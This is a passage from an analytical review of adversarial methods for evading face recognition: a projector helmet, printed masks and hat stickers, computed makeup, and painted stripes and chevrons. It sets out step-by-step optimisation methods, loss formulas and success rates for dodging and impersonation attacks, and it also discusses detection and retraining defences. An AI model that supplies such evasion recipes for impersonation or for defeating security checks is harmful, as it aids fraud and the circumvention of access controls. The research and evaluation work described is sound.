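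The team reports that errors in lining up the pattern with the face were negligible in 50 physical tests, but this applies to a person who stays in position. Petrelli and colleagues fixed a small projector to a bicycle helmet so that the pattern would move with the head. Geometric shapes prevented recognition, but projecting another person's face onto the wearer's did not. They tested the helmet only on themselves, because a version for volunteers would have taken too much engineering.

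### How the wearables compare

The evidence is strongest for the printed mask, the only one of the computed designs that dozens of people wore while walking past a camera.

| Wearable | People in the physical test | Who it is designed for | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hat sticker | 10, in still photographs | One person | Has to face the camera |
| Printed mask | 30, walking | Anyone | Software can replace the pattern |
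| Infrared cap | 1 | One person, for impersonation | Possible injury to eyes and skin |
| Halo hat | 39, walking | Anyone | Little effect on darker skin |

Unlike printed patterns, lamps need batteries, but the wearer can switch them off or adjust them as conditions change. A hat with a colourful rectangle or a glowing brim is easier for a guard to remember than a face mask, though masks are more conspicuous now than they were in 2021.

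### Presentation attack detection

Some systems use presentation attack detection, which checks whether the camera sees a live, undisguised face before the system accepts a match. In lecture slides on the subject, Marcel defines the "instrument" of an attack as the object or body part used to mislead the system, such as a mask. Normal, honest use of the system is called a "bona fide presentation".

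Busch's (2024) slides on ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for presentation attack detection, distinguish impostors, who attempt impersonation, from concealers, who attempt dodging. The standard's part on mobile devices, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 4* (2024), requires testers to state which kind of attacker a test represents. A phone that rejects printed photographs has passed a test against impostors, which is little evidence of how well a street camera would detect an adversarial mask.

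#### Depth and texture

A blink test or a check for small movements can reject a photograph of a face, but a person wearing a patterned hat or mask blinks and moves normally. Depth sensing, as in Face ID, is more useful because neither a sticker on a hat nor projected light changes the shape of the face. A mask hides the shape of the mouth and chin but not of the eyes and forehead.

Many depth cameras measure a face with infrared light, so a strong infrared lamp could disrupt them. That may help someone avoid recognition, but not unlock another person's phone, because the phone can stay locked when it gets no usable measurement.

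Texture checks look for signs of paper, fabric or a screen where there should be skin. They could detect an adversarial mask, but they would also flag everyone wearing an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues argue that projected light has an advantage because it leaves the face uncovered, while masks made to look like skin often fail liveness checks. However, a check could look for unnatural colours on the skin. Attack detectors are usually neural networks too, so an attacker may also be able to compute a pattern that fools them.

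#### Staff and the consequences of a failed check

Staff at a border gate can respond to a failed check, but a camera above a station entrance cannot stop anyone from entering. If its software flags a covered face and nobody responds, the wearer has still avoided recognition, though the flag can also lead staff to single the wearer out.

Wang and colleagues point out that some gates at stadiums and public buildings open only when the software detects a face and finds no match on a blocklist. A lamp that makes the face undetectable would keep the gate closed. To get through, a wearer on the blocklist would have to let the software detect the face but dodge recognition, which is harder than avoiding detection.

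In supervised enrolment, staff watch while the system takes a person's reference photograph. They can make sure that the picture is clear, belongs to the right person and shows no hat, mask or unusual light. This prevents anyone from storing a misleading face, as users of Fawkes hoped to do with their online photographs, but it does not stop a person from wearing a disguise later. The participants in the corridor and gate tests had clean reference photographs, and the adversarial mask still hid 29 of 30 people. Supervision at the recognition camera is therefore the stronger protection against these wearables.

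### Recognisers that the designer has not seen

Hat stickers computed for one version of ArcFace had a weaker but noticeable effect on other public recognisers. The printed mask transferred well. In digital tests, a pattern computed on a 100-layer version of ArcFace lowered the average similarity to 0.17 on a 50-layer version and 0.28 on an 18-layer version. In the corridor videos, results were similar for the original recogniser and the others. However, all these recognisers used the same basic network design, so they were an easy test of transfer.

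*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), co-written by Petiushko, tests a less similar pair. The researchers built a symmetrical grey forehead patch by adding soft blobs one at a time and keeping those that most reduced ArcFace's similarity score. They then tested it on FaceNet and SphereFace, which they had not used to design it. The table shows how often each patch prevented a match in digital tests.

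| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Computed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The patch was more effective on the two unseen recognisers than on ArcFace, but much of the difference comes from their weakness. A simple picture of another person's forehead fooled FaceNet in 68.2% of attempts. The ArcFace result is stronger evidence that the computed pattern matters, but the patch was designed using ArcFace's scores.

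Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and in daylight. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. This test did not include a blank patch for comparison. ArcFace still identified the wearers correctly in roughly a third of the frames, which may be enough for a system that acts on a single match.

The patch depends on the same part of the face as the hat sticker. Removing the patch's lower strip, just above the eyebrows, almost eliminated its effect, while trimming the top made little difference. Wearing a hat higher or having hair across that strip could therefore affect the result more than the pattern's total size.

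There is less evidence about commercial services. The forehead patch's designers did not test any, though they note that such services limit how fast a customer can submit pictures. The design needed about 10,000 queries, which would take more than eight hours at Microsoft Azure's free limit of 20 a minute, but only about 17 minutes at the default paid limit of 10 a second. Wang and colleagues report that their laser glasses also worked against commercial recognition models, so a device can transfer beyond public research software, at least when its wearer stands close to the camera.

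## Cosmetic makeup computed for one wearer

A guard may ask a traveller to take off her hat and glasses but is unlikely to ask her to remove her makeup. Several research teams have therefore tried to compute makeup that looks ordinary to people but moves the wearer's embedding far enough to fool a recogniser. Ordinary makeup also makes recognition harder, so a computed design is useful only if it works better than makeup chosen at random.

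### What ordinary makeup does

Dantcheva, Ross and Chen describe an early test in *Makeup challenges automated face recognition systems* (SPIE Newsroom, 2013). They collected four pictures of each of 99 women from YouTube makeup tutorials, two from before she put on makeup and two from after. They ran four face matchers on pairs of these pictures. The commercial matcher made substantially more errors when only one picture in a pair showed makeup than when both or neither did. Eye makeup had the strongest effect.

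Rathgeb, Dantcheva and Busch (2019), in *Impact and Detection of Facial Beautification in Face Recognition*, give figures for another of the four, which compared the texture of faces. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, rose from 3.78% without makeup to 15.89% with it. When software drew makeup on photographs of 51 other women, the rate was only 2.90% to 5.44%, though those photographs came from a different collection.

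Makeup can also make face recognition more accurate. Rathgeb and colleagues cite a test with 50 people in which the identification rate rose from about 85% to about 95% when both pictures showed a similar style of makeup. Wearing her usual makeup therefore doesn't help someone avoid recognition if her stored photograph also shows it.

Makeup affects neural recognisers much less than it affected the early matchers. *OODFace* (2024) tested 19 neural recognisers on photographs with and without makeup. At a high level of makeup, AdaFace's accuracy fell from 95.45% to 94.99% and ArcFace's from 92.61% to 91.25%. CosFace's fell the most, from 88.87% to 84.00%. The test grades makeup by strength, which suggests that software added it, so real cosmetics may have a somewhat different effect.

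### Finding the parts of the face that matter

Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, designed makeup to help its wearer evade face recognition. They computed it on FaceNet and tested it on ArcFace, which they treated as a black box.

Their method uses three photographs: a, the picture that will receive the makeup; p, another picture of the wearer; and n, a picture of someone else who is not on the operator's watchlist. They calculate

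L = max(0, d(a, n) − d(a, p) + 0.8),

where d is the squared distance between two embeddings. FaceNet's training uses a similar formula with the two distances swapped, which pulls pictures of the same person together. Here, a lower L means that the wearer looks less like herself to FaceNet and more like the other person.

Suppose the picture starts at a distance of 0.4 from the wearer's other photograph and 1.5 from the stranger's. L is then 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.9. If shading on the nose changes the distances to 0.9 and 1.2, L falls to 1.1. The gradient of L shows in advance which pixels would affect L most, and the team displays it as a heatmap on the face. Areas such as the nose and cheeks can stand out.

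The rest of the method works as follows:

1. Find the most influential area on the heatmap.
2. Add makeup there by hand in YouCam Makeup, an application that draws cosmetics on photographs.
3. Check whether FaceNet still matches the picture to the wearer. If it does, compute a new heatmap and add more makeup.
4. Stop as soon as the match fails, because further makeup would look less natural.
5. Give the finished picture to a makeup artist, who copies it onto the wearer's face.

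The gradient determines only the area, and a person chooses the makeup. The team allowed eye shadow, eyelashes, blush, lipstick, contouring and changes to eyebrow shape. They excluded drawn shapes and colours that people don't wear every day, such as blue or green on the lips.

### Twenty people in a corridor

Ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 walked along a corridor with two cameras at different angles and in different lighting. Each person walked three times: without makeup, with random makeup and with computed makeup. The random makeup also looked natural, and was on average slightly more intense than the computed makeup. The face recognition system held two frontal photographs of each participant and thousands of pictures of other people.

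In the image files, ArcFace recognised every participant with random makeup and none with computed makeup. The table gives the average percentage of corridor frames with a detected face in which the system recognised the participant.

| Participants | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

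The random makeup is a good control because it shows that the artist's work alone does not explain the result. Random makeup slightly raised the recognition rate for three participants. The computed makeup prevented recognition in every frame for 12 of the 20 participants, and the highest recognition rate among the other eight was 5.22%.

The system raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames. It raised no alerts for people in computed makeup, but missed only one person in random makeup. However, if the true alert rate for computed makeup were 14%, a test of 20 people would still produce no alerts about 5% of the time.

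The strict threshold also made the wearers harder to recognise. Guetta and colleagues report a cosine distance threshold of 0.42, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.58. The corridor test of the printed mask used a similarity threshold of 0.38 and recognised bare faces in 74.8% of frames, compared with 47.57% in the makeup test. The cameras and participants also differed, but a lower threshold would probably allow more people to be recognised through the makeup. The test also doesn't show whether the wearers would appear near the top of an investigator's list of candidates.

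### Eye shadow for impersonation

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adv-Makeup*, attempt impersonation, and change only the area around the eyes. They train a generator to draw eye shadow, with a second network that judges whether the result looks like real makeup. Further penalties discourage visible edges and differences in style between the eye shadow and the surrounding skin. To make the wearer resemble a target person, the program minimises

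1 − cos(F(target), F(wearer with eye shadow)),

where F is a recogniser that turns a picture into an embedding.

Yin and colleagues want the eye shadow to work on recognisers that were not used to create it. In each round, the program calculates an update to the generator using some of its recognisers, then tests the updated generator on one it left out. The final update combines both results, which favours eye shadow that works on more than one recogniser.

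The test used 1,000 pairs of people from a collection of makeup photographs. Each column in the table gives the impersonation success rate against one recogniser, using designs computed on the other three. All the changes were digital.

| Method | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye shadow | 23.25% | 59.06% | 33.17% | 63.74% |
| Eye shadow, without the left-out recogniser | 21.43% | 56.17% | 32.61% | 61.62% |
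| Eyeglass frames | 8.05% | 28.91% | 14.33% | 34.35% |
| Hat sticker | 8.04% | 34.22% | 12.21% | 41.36% |

The eye shadow did much better than the frames and the sticker. Leaving out a recogniser added less than three percentage points, so most of the advantage must come from something else, such as the position of the makeup. The results were much weaker on LFW, a collection of mostly low-quality pictures from the web. Eye shadow succeeded in 5.98% to 22.03% of attempts there, and the hat sticker came within two percentage points of it on two of the four recognisers.

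Yin and colleagues did not compare the makeup with ordinary eye shadow, so their figures don't show how much of the effect comes from the computed design. They intended their thresholds to accept 1% of pairs of different people, but the thresholds may be too low, a problem Parlayıcı and colleagues found in many papers.

For the physical test, the team printed the eye shadow as temporary tattoos and stuck them around the eyes of 20 people. The tattoos worked better than printed glasses and hat stickers against two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's. This is evidence that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but not that someone could reproduce it with a brush. Guetta and colleagues also consider the tattoo too conspicuous.

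### Changing the style of the whole face

*ImU* (An, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also attempts impersonation, but allows changes to the whole face, including lipstick, eyebrows, contouring and skin colour. It uses StyleGAN, a network that generates portraits from lists of numbers. Changing the numbers changes the portrait's features and style.

The program first finds a list wᵢ that reproduces each of several photographs of the wearer, taken from different angles. It then looks for one change d that it can add to all of them. In simplified form, it minimises

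the average over i of loss(G(wᵢ + d), t), with |dⱼ| ≤ c · σⱼ for every j.

G is StyleGAN and t is the target person. The loss falls as the recogniser becomes more confident that the picture shows t. Using the same d for every photograph keeps the makeup consistent when the wearer turns her head.

The second part of the formula keeps the face looking natural. It lets the program change the j-th number by at most c times σⱼ, which measures how much that number normally varies. If c is 0.5, a number that typically varies by 100 may change by 50, while one that typically varies by 1 may change by only 0.5. When An and colleagues instead limited the overall distance, without allowing for these differences, one of the faces turned green.

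In image files, the method had success rates close to 100% for 12 people when the team had full access to the recogniser. However, the main tests used only targets from the 20 people whose faces the recogniser scored as most similar to the wearer's. When the team allowed any target, the average success rate fell to about 44%, compared with 51% for computed eyeglass frames.

The team then asked cosmetology students to apply the makeup to real faces. The students worked from the original picture, the computed picture and an image of the difference between them. Afterward, the team photographed the wearer and calculated the difference again. The students corrected the makeup until the two differences matched.

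In one demonstration, the team trained a classifier on the commercial service Clarifai to recognise eight people. Makeup gave the wearer a pinker face, pink lips and shorter, arched eyebrows. The classifier's confidence that he was the target rose from at most 3% to between 92% and 98% in four photographs. But the classifier could choose only among eight names, which makes a wrong match much easier than in a system that can reject a stranger.

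Other photographs fooled VGG16, which distinguishes about 2,600 people. These are demonstrations, and An and colleagues report no success rate for a group of people wearing real cosmetics.

| Method | Aim | Tested in image files | Tested on people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guetta and colleagues | Dodging | 20 people | Cosmetics on the same 20 people, walking |
| Yin and colleagues | Impersonation | 1,000 pairs in each of two collections | Temporary tattoos on 20 people |
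| An and colleagues | Impersonation | 12 people | Cosmetics, in a few demonstrations |

AMT-GAN and other tools that draw makeup only in image files have no entry in the last column. The corridor test is the best evidence that computed makeup works on skin, but it is evidence only for dodging.

### Makeup as a material

Makeup moves with the skin, so it can't slip like glasses or bend like a paper sticker. It also leaves the mouth and eyes uncovered, which may help where an operator forbids masks. But it can change only colour and shading. A dark line beside the nose can make the nose look narrower to an ordinary camera, but it barely changes the shape that a depth sensor measures.

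Infrared cameras that record heat are also harder to fool. Identity Week's *new face recognition tool can see under make up* describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment in which a form of thermal imaging was much more robust to face paint than visible-light imaging, and somewhat more robust to cosmetics. Ordinary street cameras do not record thermal images.

Nobody can copy a picture onto a face exactly, and neither the cosmetics nor the camera will reproduce its colours perfectly. Broad areas of shading can still work despite these errors. If a face 15 centimetres wide takes up 50 pixels, a brush stroke 2 millimetres out of place is off by less than one pixel, though even that would ruin fine noise. The corridor test suggests that a professional can copy the design well enough, but it doesn't show whether an untrained person could do so at home.

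Makeup also smudges and wears off, especially in heat or rain or when the wearer touches her face, while a printed object keeps roughly the same pattern every day. None of the three teams reports how well the makeup works after several hours, or whether a second application of the same design works as well as the first.

The main advantage of makeup is that it can look normal. Guetta and colleagues restricted the colours and products for this reason, but did not ask observers whether the finished faces looked suspicious. An and colleagues asked people online, and far more of them said computed glasses were noticeable than said the changes made by *ImU* were. But the participants saw pictures on a screen, and the same makeup may attract more attention on a man in a place where few men wear any.

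Light makeup may not stop people who know the wearer from recognising her. According to SPIE Newsroom, psychologists found that light makeup makes faces slightly easier for people to recognise, while heavy makeup makes them much harder.

Rathgeb and colleagues report that software can detect makeup with more than 90% accuracy, but detecting makeup does not show whether the wearer is trying to avoid recognition. An operator therefore cannot simply reject everyone who wears it. The software can instead, for example, remove the makeup digitally or copy the makeup in the stored photograph onto the new picture before comparing the two.

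Another option is to retrain the recogniser. *AIFR* (2026) retrained ArcFace on pairs of ordinary portraits and versions with digital makeup, as a comparison for its own method. An operator could try the same with photographs of computed makeup. Adversarial training on ordinary pixel noise is less promising, since An and colleagues found it ineffective against their style changes.

### Different skin tones

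Guetta and colleagues report results separately for men and women, but not for different skin tones. The brown contouring shades they used would contrast less with some skin tones than with others, so the designs may need different products for some wearers, and the success rate may differ.

An and colleagues compared skin tones only in image files. The table shows how often their method fooled one classifier when they chose targets at random from people with dark or light skin.

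| Wearer | Target with dark skin | Target with light skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark skin | 98.44% | 53.98% |
| Light skin | 59.38% | 62.50% |

Only about 5% of the people in the classifier's training photographs had dark skin. An and colleagues suggest that the classifier therefore already ranked these few people as the closest matches for a dark-skinned wearer, which made impersonation easier. Their attack on a different recogniser, which compares embeddings, succeeded close to 100% of the time. The large difference in the table may therefore come more from the classifier and its training data than from the makeup.

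Ordinary makeup can also affect groups differently, and the pattern depends on the recogniser. *CounterFace* (2024) tested heavy makeup on computer-generated faces. In one version of the test, Face++ failed to match 10.67% of Asian men but no white women, while AdaFace failed only on white men, at 5.33%. Judging by the percentages, each group probably had about 75 comparisons, so 10.67% would be only eight failures.

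### Newer recognisers

ArcFace was published in 2019, and the VGG16 face network is older. None of the three teams tested cosmetics on skin against AdaFace, MagFace or QMagFace. Ordinary makeup has little effect on AdaFace, but computed makeup might still work against it, since ArcFace also handled random makeup in image files but failed on every computed design. However, QMagFace recognised many people through patterned face coverings that had worked against earlier models, so the 1.22% from 2021 may be far too low for a current system.

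*Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (2021) lists several collections of photographs of people who used makeup to hide their identity or impersonate someone, including one with 410 people. A larger test could use these photographs as a baseline for newer recognisers, but testing computed makeup would still require an artist to make up each participant, because each design is for one face.

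## Painted stripes and chevrons tested on twenty people

Researchers at the University of Luxembourg looked for simpler patterns that amateurs could paint on anyone. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, released in March 2026, they tested the same patterns as digital overlays on photographs, in AI-generated pictures, and in paint on 20 people. The best pattern worked far better in both simulations than on real faces.

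### Patterns that people can paint

The patterns are stripes or chevrons (rows of V shapes), and the program can change only their width, angle and colours. A two-colour pattern has eight numbers to adjust, one for the width, one for the angle and three for each colour. The eyeglass frames of 2016 had about 3,300 pixels to adjust.

Each stripe must be between a sixteenth and half of the picture's width. If the picture is 16 centimetres wide, the narrowest stripe is 1 centimetre wide, which a person can paint by hand. Stripes can run at any angle.

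An "unconstrained" search can use any colour, while a "constrained" search has to stay close to a list of permitted colours. Every ten rounds, the program moves each colour to within 4 steps of the nearest permitted one on the 0 to 255 scale. The researchers see the constrained search as useful for military camouflage, where a bright colour would give the wearer away.

The search works like this:

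1. Detect, align and crop the faces in a set of photographs, and mark the areas to paint.
2. Draw a random pattern and blend it into those areas at 40% opacity.
3. Calculate the embedding of each painted picture and its cosine similarity to a reference picture of the same person.
4. Change the width, angle and colours slightly in the direction that lowers the average similarity.
5. Bring any value that has gone outside its limits back inside them, redraw the pattern and repeat from step 3.

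In symbols, the program calculates

L = average over all faces of cos(f(x'), r),

where x' is a painted picture, f turns it into an embedding and r is the reference embedding. It then replaces the pattern's width w, angle a and colours C with

(w, a, C) − η · ∇L.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the similarity, and η sets the step size. If the average similarity is 0.60 with stripes at 40 degrees, and each extra degree lowers it by 0.002, turning the stripes to 45 degrees should lower it to about 0.59. The program adjusts the width and colours in the same step.

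The search stops after 500 rounds, or earlier if 100 rounds bring no improvement, and keeps the pattern that produced the fewest correct matches. The team ran it from ten random starting points on each of four recognisers, using LFW photographs of 1,680 people. The best patterns usually ran diagonally and had many narrow stripes, but no particular colours stood out.

### Results in simulation

The study covers ten recognisers. Seven are convolutional networks: three sizes of IResNet, two versions of FaceNet, and two more IResNets trained on computer-generated faces. The other three, SwinFace, TransFace and EdgeFace, are transformers. Accuracy appears to mean the share of same-person picture pairs that a recogniser accepted as a match, so lower accuracy is better for the wearer.

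In the overlay tests, patterns transferred well between recognisers. The best unconstrained chevron computed on FaceNet lowered TransFace's accuracy to 0.364, while the best one computed on TransFace itself lowered it only to 0.466. Full access to the target is normally a large advantage, but here the search may have got stuck on a mediocre pattern for TransFace. A pattern defined by eight or so numbers also probably leaves little room to exploit the quirks of a single network.

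The team also overlaid 100 random patterns on photographs of 100 people. On average, the patterns had almost no effect on the accuracy of TransFace (0.999) or the IResNet50 trained on real faces (0.997), but they lowered one FaceNet's accuracy to 0.844. One pattern lowered it to 0.270. Someone who tried many patterns against an old recogniser could find an effective one by luck and might wrongly conclude that it would work on others.

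To allow for painting errors, the researchers made ten slightly different copies of each optimised pattern. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, and by about four at most. But the colours in the copies differed by no more than 4 steps out of 255, and a person painting a cheek in poor light could easily make larger errors.

A flat overlay also doesn't follow the shape of the face. For the second simulation, the team gave GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT, a photograph, a pattern and an example of the two blended together, and asked for a picture of the painted face. They did this for 32 people. As a control, they had the generator redraw the photographs without a pattern, and every recogniser still matched at least 98% of the pairs.

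### Painting the participants

The 20 participants included white, African, South Asian and East Asian people. Three painters applied the patterns with water-based paint and paint sticks. Each pattern took 5 to 10 minutes to apply and about as long to clean off.

The team photographed each person from the front, from both sides, with the chin up and with the chin down, at two distances. They took each shot without paint and with each of three patterns: a random one, the chevron that had done best in the generated images, and a stripe in the permitted colours. This produced 800 photographs, and additional ones of people who normally wear glasses, with and without them, brought the total to 1,120.

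The table shows the average accuracy of the ten recognisers.

| Pattern | Generated images | Real faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.949 |
| Stripe, permitted colours | 0.693 | 0.828 |
| Chevron, any colours | 0.262 | 0.802 |

The random pattern, which served as the control, raised the share of failed matches from 0.5% to 5.1%, so paint alone had some effect. The chevron raised it to 19.8%, and most of that increase must come from the choice of pattern. The computed patterns worked, but the recognisers still matched about four in five comparisons.

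Face paint that makes one comparison in five fail gives little protection from a video camera. If comparisons were independent, the chance of avoiding a match in five frames in a row would be about 3 in 10,000. The true chance is higher because frames of the same person resemble each other, but a system that needs only one matching frame would still have many chances to get one.

The chevron's lead over the stripe shrank from 43 percentage points in the generated images to less than 3 on real faces. With 20 people, a difference this small could easily be due to chance, however many photographs the team took of each person. Among the patterns in permitted colours, the best was a chevron that lowered average accuracy to 0.453 in the generated images, but the team did not paint it on anyone.

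### Why the simulations were wrong

Averaged over four recognisers, accuracy with the simulated overlay was 0.292 for the chevron and 0.689 for the stripe, close to the figures for the generated images. This agreement between the two simulations is weak evidence that either is accurate.

The image generator seems to have caused part of the error. None of the 100 random overlays had lowered IResNet100's accuracy below 0.960, but the random pattern later used in the trial lowered it to 0.762 in the generated images. When people wore that pattern in real paint, accuracy was 0.984. The generator may have altered the faces more when it added a pattern than when it redrew them without one, in which case the control without a pattern would not have revealed the problem.

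The photographs also differed. The LFW pictures come from different places and times, while the team took all of each trial participant's photographs on the same day, in consistent light and at high quality, so even the unpainted pictures were easier to match. The gap between the results for simulated and real paint therefore reflects differences in both the paint and the photographs. Overlaying the patterns on the participants' own unpainted photographs would help separate the two effects.

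### Large differences between recognisers

The results vary widely around the averages. Where the study used more than one version of a network, the name in brackets in this table is the set of faces that version was trained on.

| Recogniser | Random, real faces | Stripe, real faces | Chevron, real faces | Chevron, generated images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 0.908 | 0.623 | 0.487 | 0.162 |
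| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 0.900 | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.035 |
| IResNet50 (SFace, synthetic) | 0.902 | 0.677 | 0.680 | 0.041 |
| IResNet50 (IDiff-Face, synthetic) | 0.907 | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.365 |
| IResNet50 (Glint360K) | 0.957 | 0.829 | 0.801 | 0.310 |
| TransFace | 0.971 | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.497 |
| SwinFace | 0.985 | 0.968 | 0.941 | 0.487 |
| EdgeFace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.944 | 0.442 |
| IResNet100 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.950 | 0.117 |
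| IResNet18 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.168 |

The chevron prevented about half of the matches by the two FaceNets but fewer than one in ten by the transformers. Earlier tests of worn patterns often used FaceNet, so their success rates may be a poor guide to how well such patterns work against newer systems.

*Adversarial Camouflage* concludes that transformers are much more robust than convolutional networks. The generated images support this more clearly than the trial does. In the trial, the two recognisers that resisted the painted chevron best, IResNet18 and IResNet100, are both convolutional. Size doesn't explain the pattern either, because IResNet50 did much worse than both the smaller and the larger version, although all three were trained on the same collection of real faces.

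The study also finds that simulation generally ranks patterns and recognisers correctly. It did so for the three painted patterns, but IResNet100 was the third most vulnerable recogniser to the chevron in the generated images and the second most robust in the trial. Such images could badly mislead anyone using them to decide which recognisers a pattern will defeat.

### Lower similarity, but still a match

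The paint changed the embeddings, and the computed patterns moved the median similarity between photographs of the same person noticeably closer to the threshold. The drop in similarity was often too small to prevent a match, as with the woman at the station, whose score fell from 0.72 to 0.45.

Whether a pattern prevents a match depends on both the original similarity score and how much the pattern lowers it. Suppose a pattern lowers similarity by 0.30 and the threshold is 0.35. Two web photographs of a person, taken years apart, might score 0.60 without the pattern and 0.30 with it, so they would no longer match. Two studio photographs taken on the same afternoon might score 0.80 without it and 0.50 with it, so they would still match.

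### Would a stricter threshold help the wearer?

The researchers suggest that their patterns might work better against systems with stricter thresholds. They are right about the direction of the effect, since raising a threshold can only remove matches. Many operators would plausibly use a higher threshold than the trial did. The team set each recogniser's threshold using the participants' unpainted photographs, and 20 people form only 190 pairs of different people. That is far too few to find the threshold for one false match in a million, NIST's default for verification tests.

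The study reports accuracy at only one threshold per recogniser, so how much the wearer would gain is unknown. An operator who finds that the recogniser is missing painted faces can also lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

A stricter threshold doesn't affect investigators who search without one. In those searches, the paint helps only if other people in the gallery score higher than the wearer.

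### Would a larger gallery help?

The second suggestion is that the patterns would work better in very large galleries, such as Aadhaar, India's national identity database. There is good reason to expect this, since NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who look alike. If paint lowers a woman's similarity to her own photograph to 0.50, she may still rank first among 100 people whose best wrong score is 0.35. But in a gallery of a million, several strangers might score 0.55 and rank above her.

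Petrelli and colleagues ran the best test. Their patterned face coverings became much more effective when the gallery grew by 3,000 people, and so did dusty safety goggles. QMagFace identified half of the white participants wearing goggles when the gallery held only the 39 participants, and 24% with the larger gallery. Identifications fell from six of nine to one among brown participants, and from three of eight to one among black participants. Recognition of uncovered faces hardly changed.

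A larger gallery can sometimes help the software recognise the wearer. Petrelli and colleagues' software identified a person by majority vote over the frames of a video. Suppose four of ten frames match the wearer, five match one stranger and one matches nobody, so the software picks the stranger. If the gallery grows and two of the stranger's frames now match somebody new, the software picks the wearer, who has the most votes with four. A similar effect may explain why recognition of white participants rose from 57% to 65% when they wore the hat with coloured lights.

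The researchers found no significant difference between adding 1,000 and 3,000 people, so the results cannot show what would happen with a billion. The goggles and fabric also hid part of the face, unlike stripes of paint. The suggestion about large galleries is reasonable, but nobody has tested it with the chevron.

### Phones that stayed locked

Several participants in the Luxembourg trial said Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore one of the computed patterns. The researchers think a strict threshold may be the reason. Apple does set a demanding standard. Its *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million.

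Another possible reason is that Face ID compares a depth map and an infrared picture, while the Luxembourg team computed the patterns on ordinary colour photographs. Two colours that contrast strongly in daylight may look alike in infrared, or the reverse. The paint's material can matter as well as its pattern. A US Air Force photograph caption by Nichols (2026), in *Tactical application*, describes a face paint that reduces the wearer's infrared signature, though nothing suggests that the trial used such paint.

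Face ID can also reject a face for reasons unrelated to the similarity score. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, it uses neural networks to match the face, check the user's attention and detect attempts at deception. Paint could trigger the deception check even if the face would have matched.

The reports do not include the number of attempts or a comparison with the random pattern. Petrelli and colleagues have a similar anecdote about a researcher who could not unlock their phone while wearing the dusty goggles. Those goggles hid only half of the white participants from QMagFace when the gallery was small.

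Face ID also updates its stored data if it finds a close match and the user then enters the passcode. A wearer who does this in paint could help her phone to recognise her painted face.

### Conditions that favoured the recognisers, and others that didn't

The trial used good light and same-day photographs, which made it hard for the wearer to avoid a match. A watchlist photograph may be many years old, and NIST (2021) lists higher miss rates when more time has passed between the two pictures. With an old photograph, paint might be enough to push a doubtful match below the threshold.

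That advantage is shrinking as recognisers improve. In slides on face recognition, Grother of NIST gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

Ordinary glasses did not improve the disguise. On average, accuracy was 1.88 percentage points higher when participants wore their glasses, though not for the FaceNets. The glasses may have covered some of the paint around the eyes.

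Other conditions favoured the wearer. All ten recognisers were public research models, and Wei and colleagues describe transfer to unknown commercial systems as a central challenge for worn perturbations. None had been trained on faces with these patterns. An operator could use the overlay method to add stripes and chevrons to thousands of ordinary photographs and retrain a recogniser on them. Using one pattern for everybody is convenient for wearers, but it means the operator would need to retrain the recogniser on only that pattern.

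Researchers expect the same problem with striped paint on military vehicles. In the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys says that the stripes make trucks look unlike a classifier's training images, but that any particular paint job would have "a brief shelf life". The classifier's owner would first need thousands of pictures of painted trucks. Painted faces are easier to simulate because the operator already has plenty of pictures of unpainted faces.

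### Covering the face instead

The Luxembourg researchers say covering the face would be simpler and give stronger anonymity in most situations. They present the paint as a way to raise the cost of mass surveillance, not to make the wearer completely anonymous.

The earlier tests suggest that a covering should hide the eyes and the bridge of the nose, so a plain disposable mask is not enough. The wearer can pull a fabric neck tube up over them, or back down, in seconds. Paint takes several minutes to apply and to wash off, and it draws attention much as CV Dazzle does. It makes more sense where rules forbid coverings but allow paint, or where painted faces are common.

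Soldiers are one such group, and the Luxembourg Army paid for the study. Cylab's *Facial RECognition Prevention* describes a joint Belgian and Luxembourg project, running until June 2028, to protect soldiers who appear in press photographs of parades. An adversary could match these photographs with social media profiles and then threaten or blackmail the soldiers or their families. The adversary's photographs would be older and more varied than those used in the trial, which helps the soldier, but the adversary could take as long as necessary and check every candidate by eye.

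Two of the study's authors have since taken part in further tests at Belgium's Royal Military Academy (RMA). RMA's *Face Camouflage Campaign 1* (2026) and *Face Camouflage Campaign 2* (2026) describe sessions in April and May in which student volunteers painted their faces in the military style, then with stripes, and finally however they liked. Neither entry gives results. The last condition could show whether the stripes work better than designs the students choose for themselves.

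## Patterned clothing against person detectors

A shirt has far more room for a pattern than a cheek or a pair of glasses, but face recognisers do not use the part of the body it covers. Researchers therefore design patterned clothing against person detectors. A security system may use a person detector to raise an alarm when somebody enters a closed building, so a person the detector misses can enter without setting off the alarm.

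### Hundreds of candidate boxes

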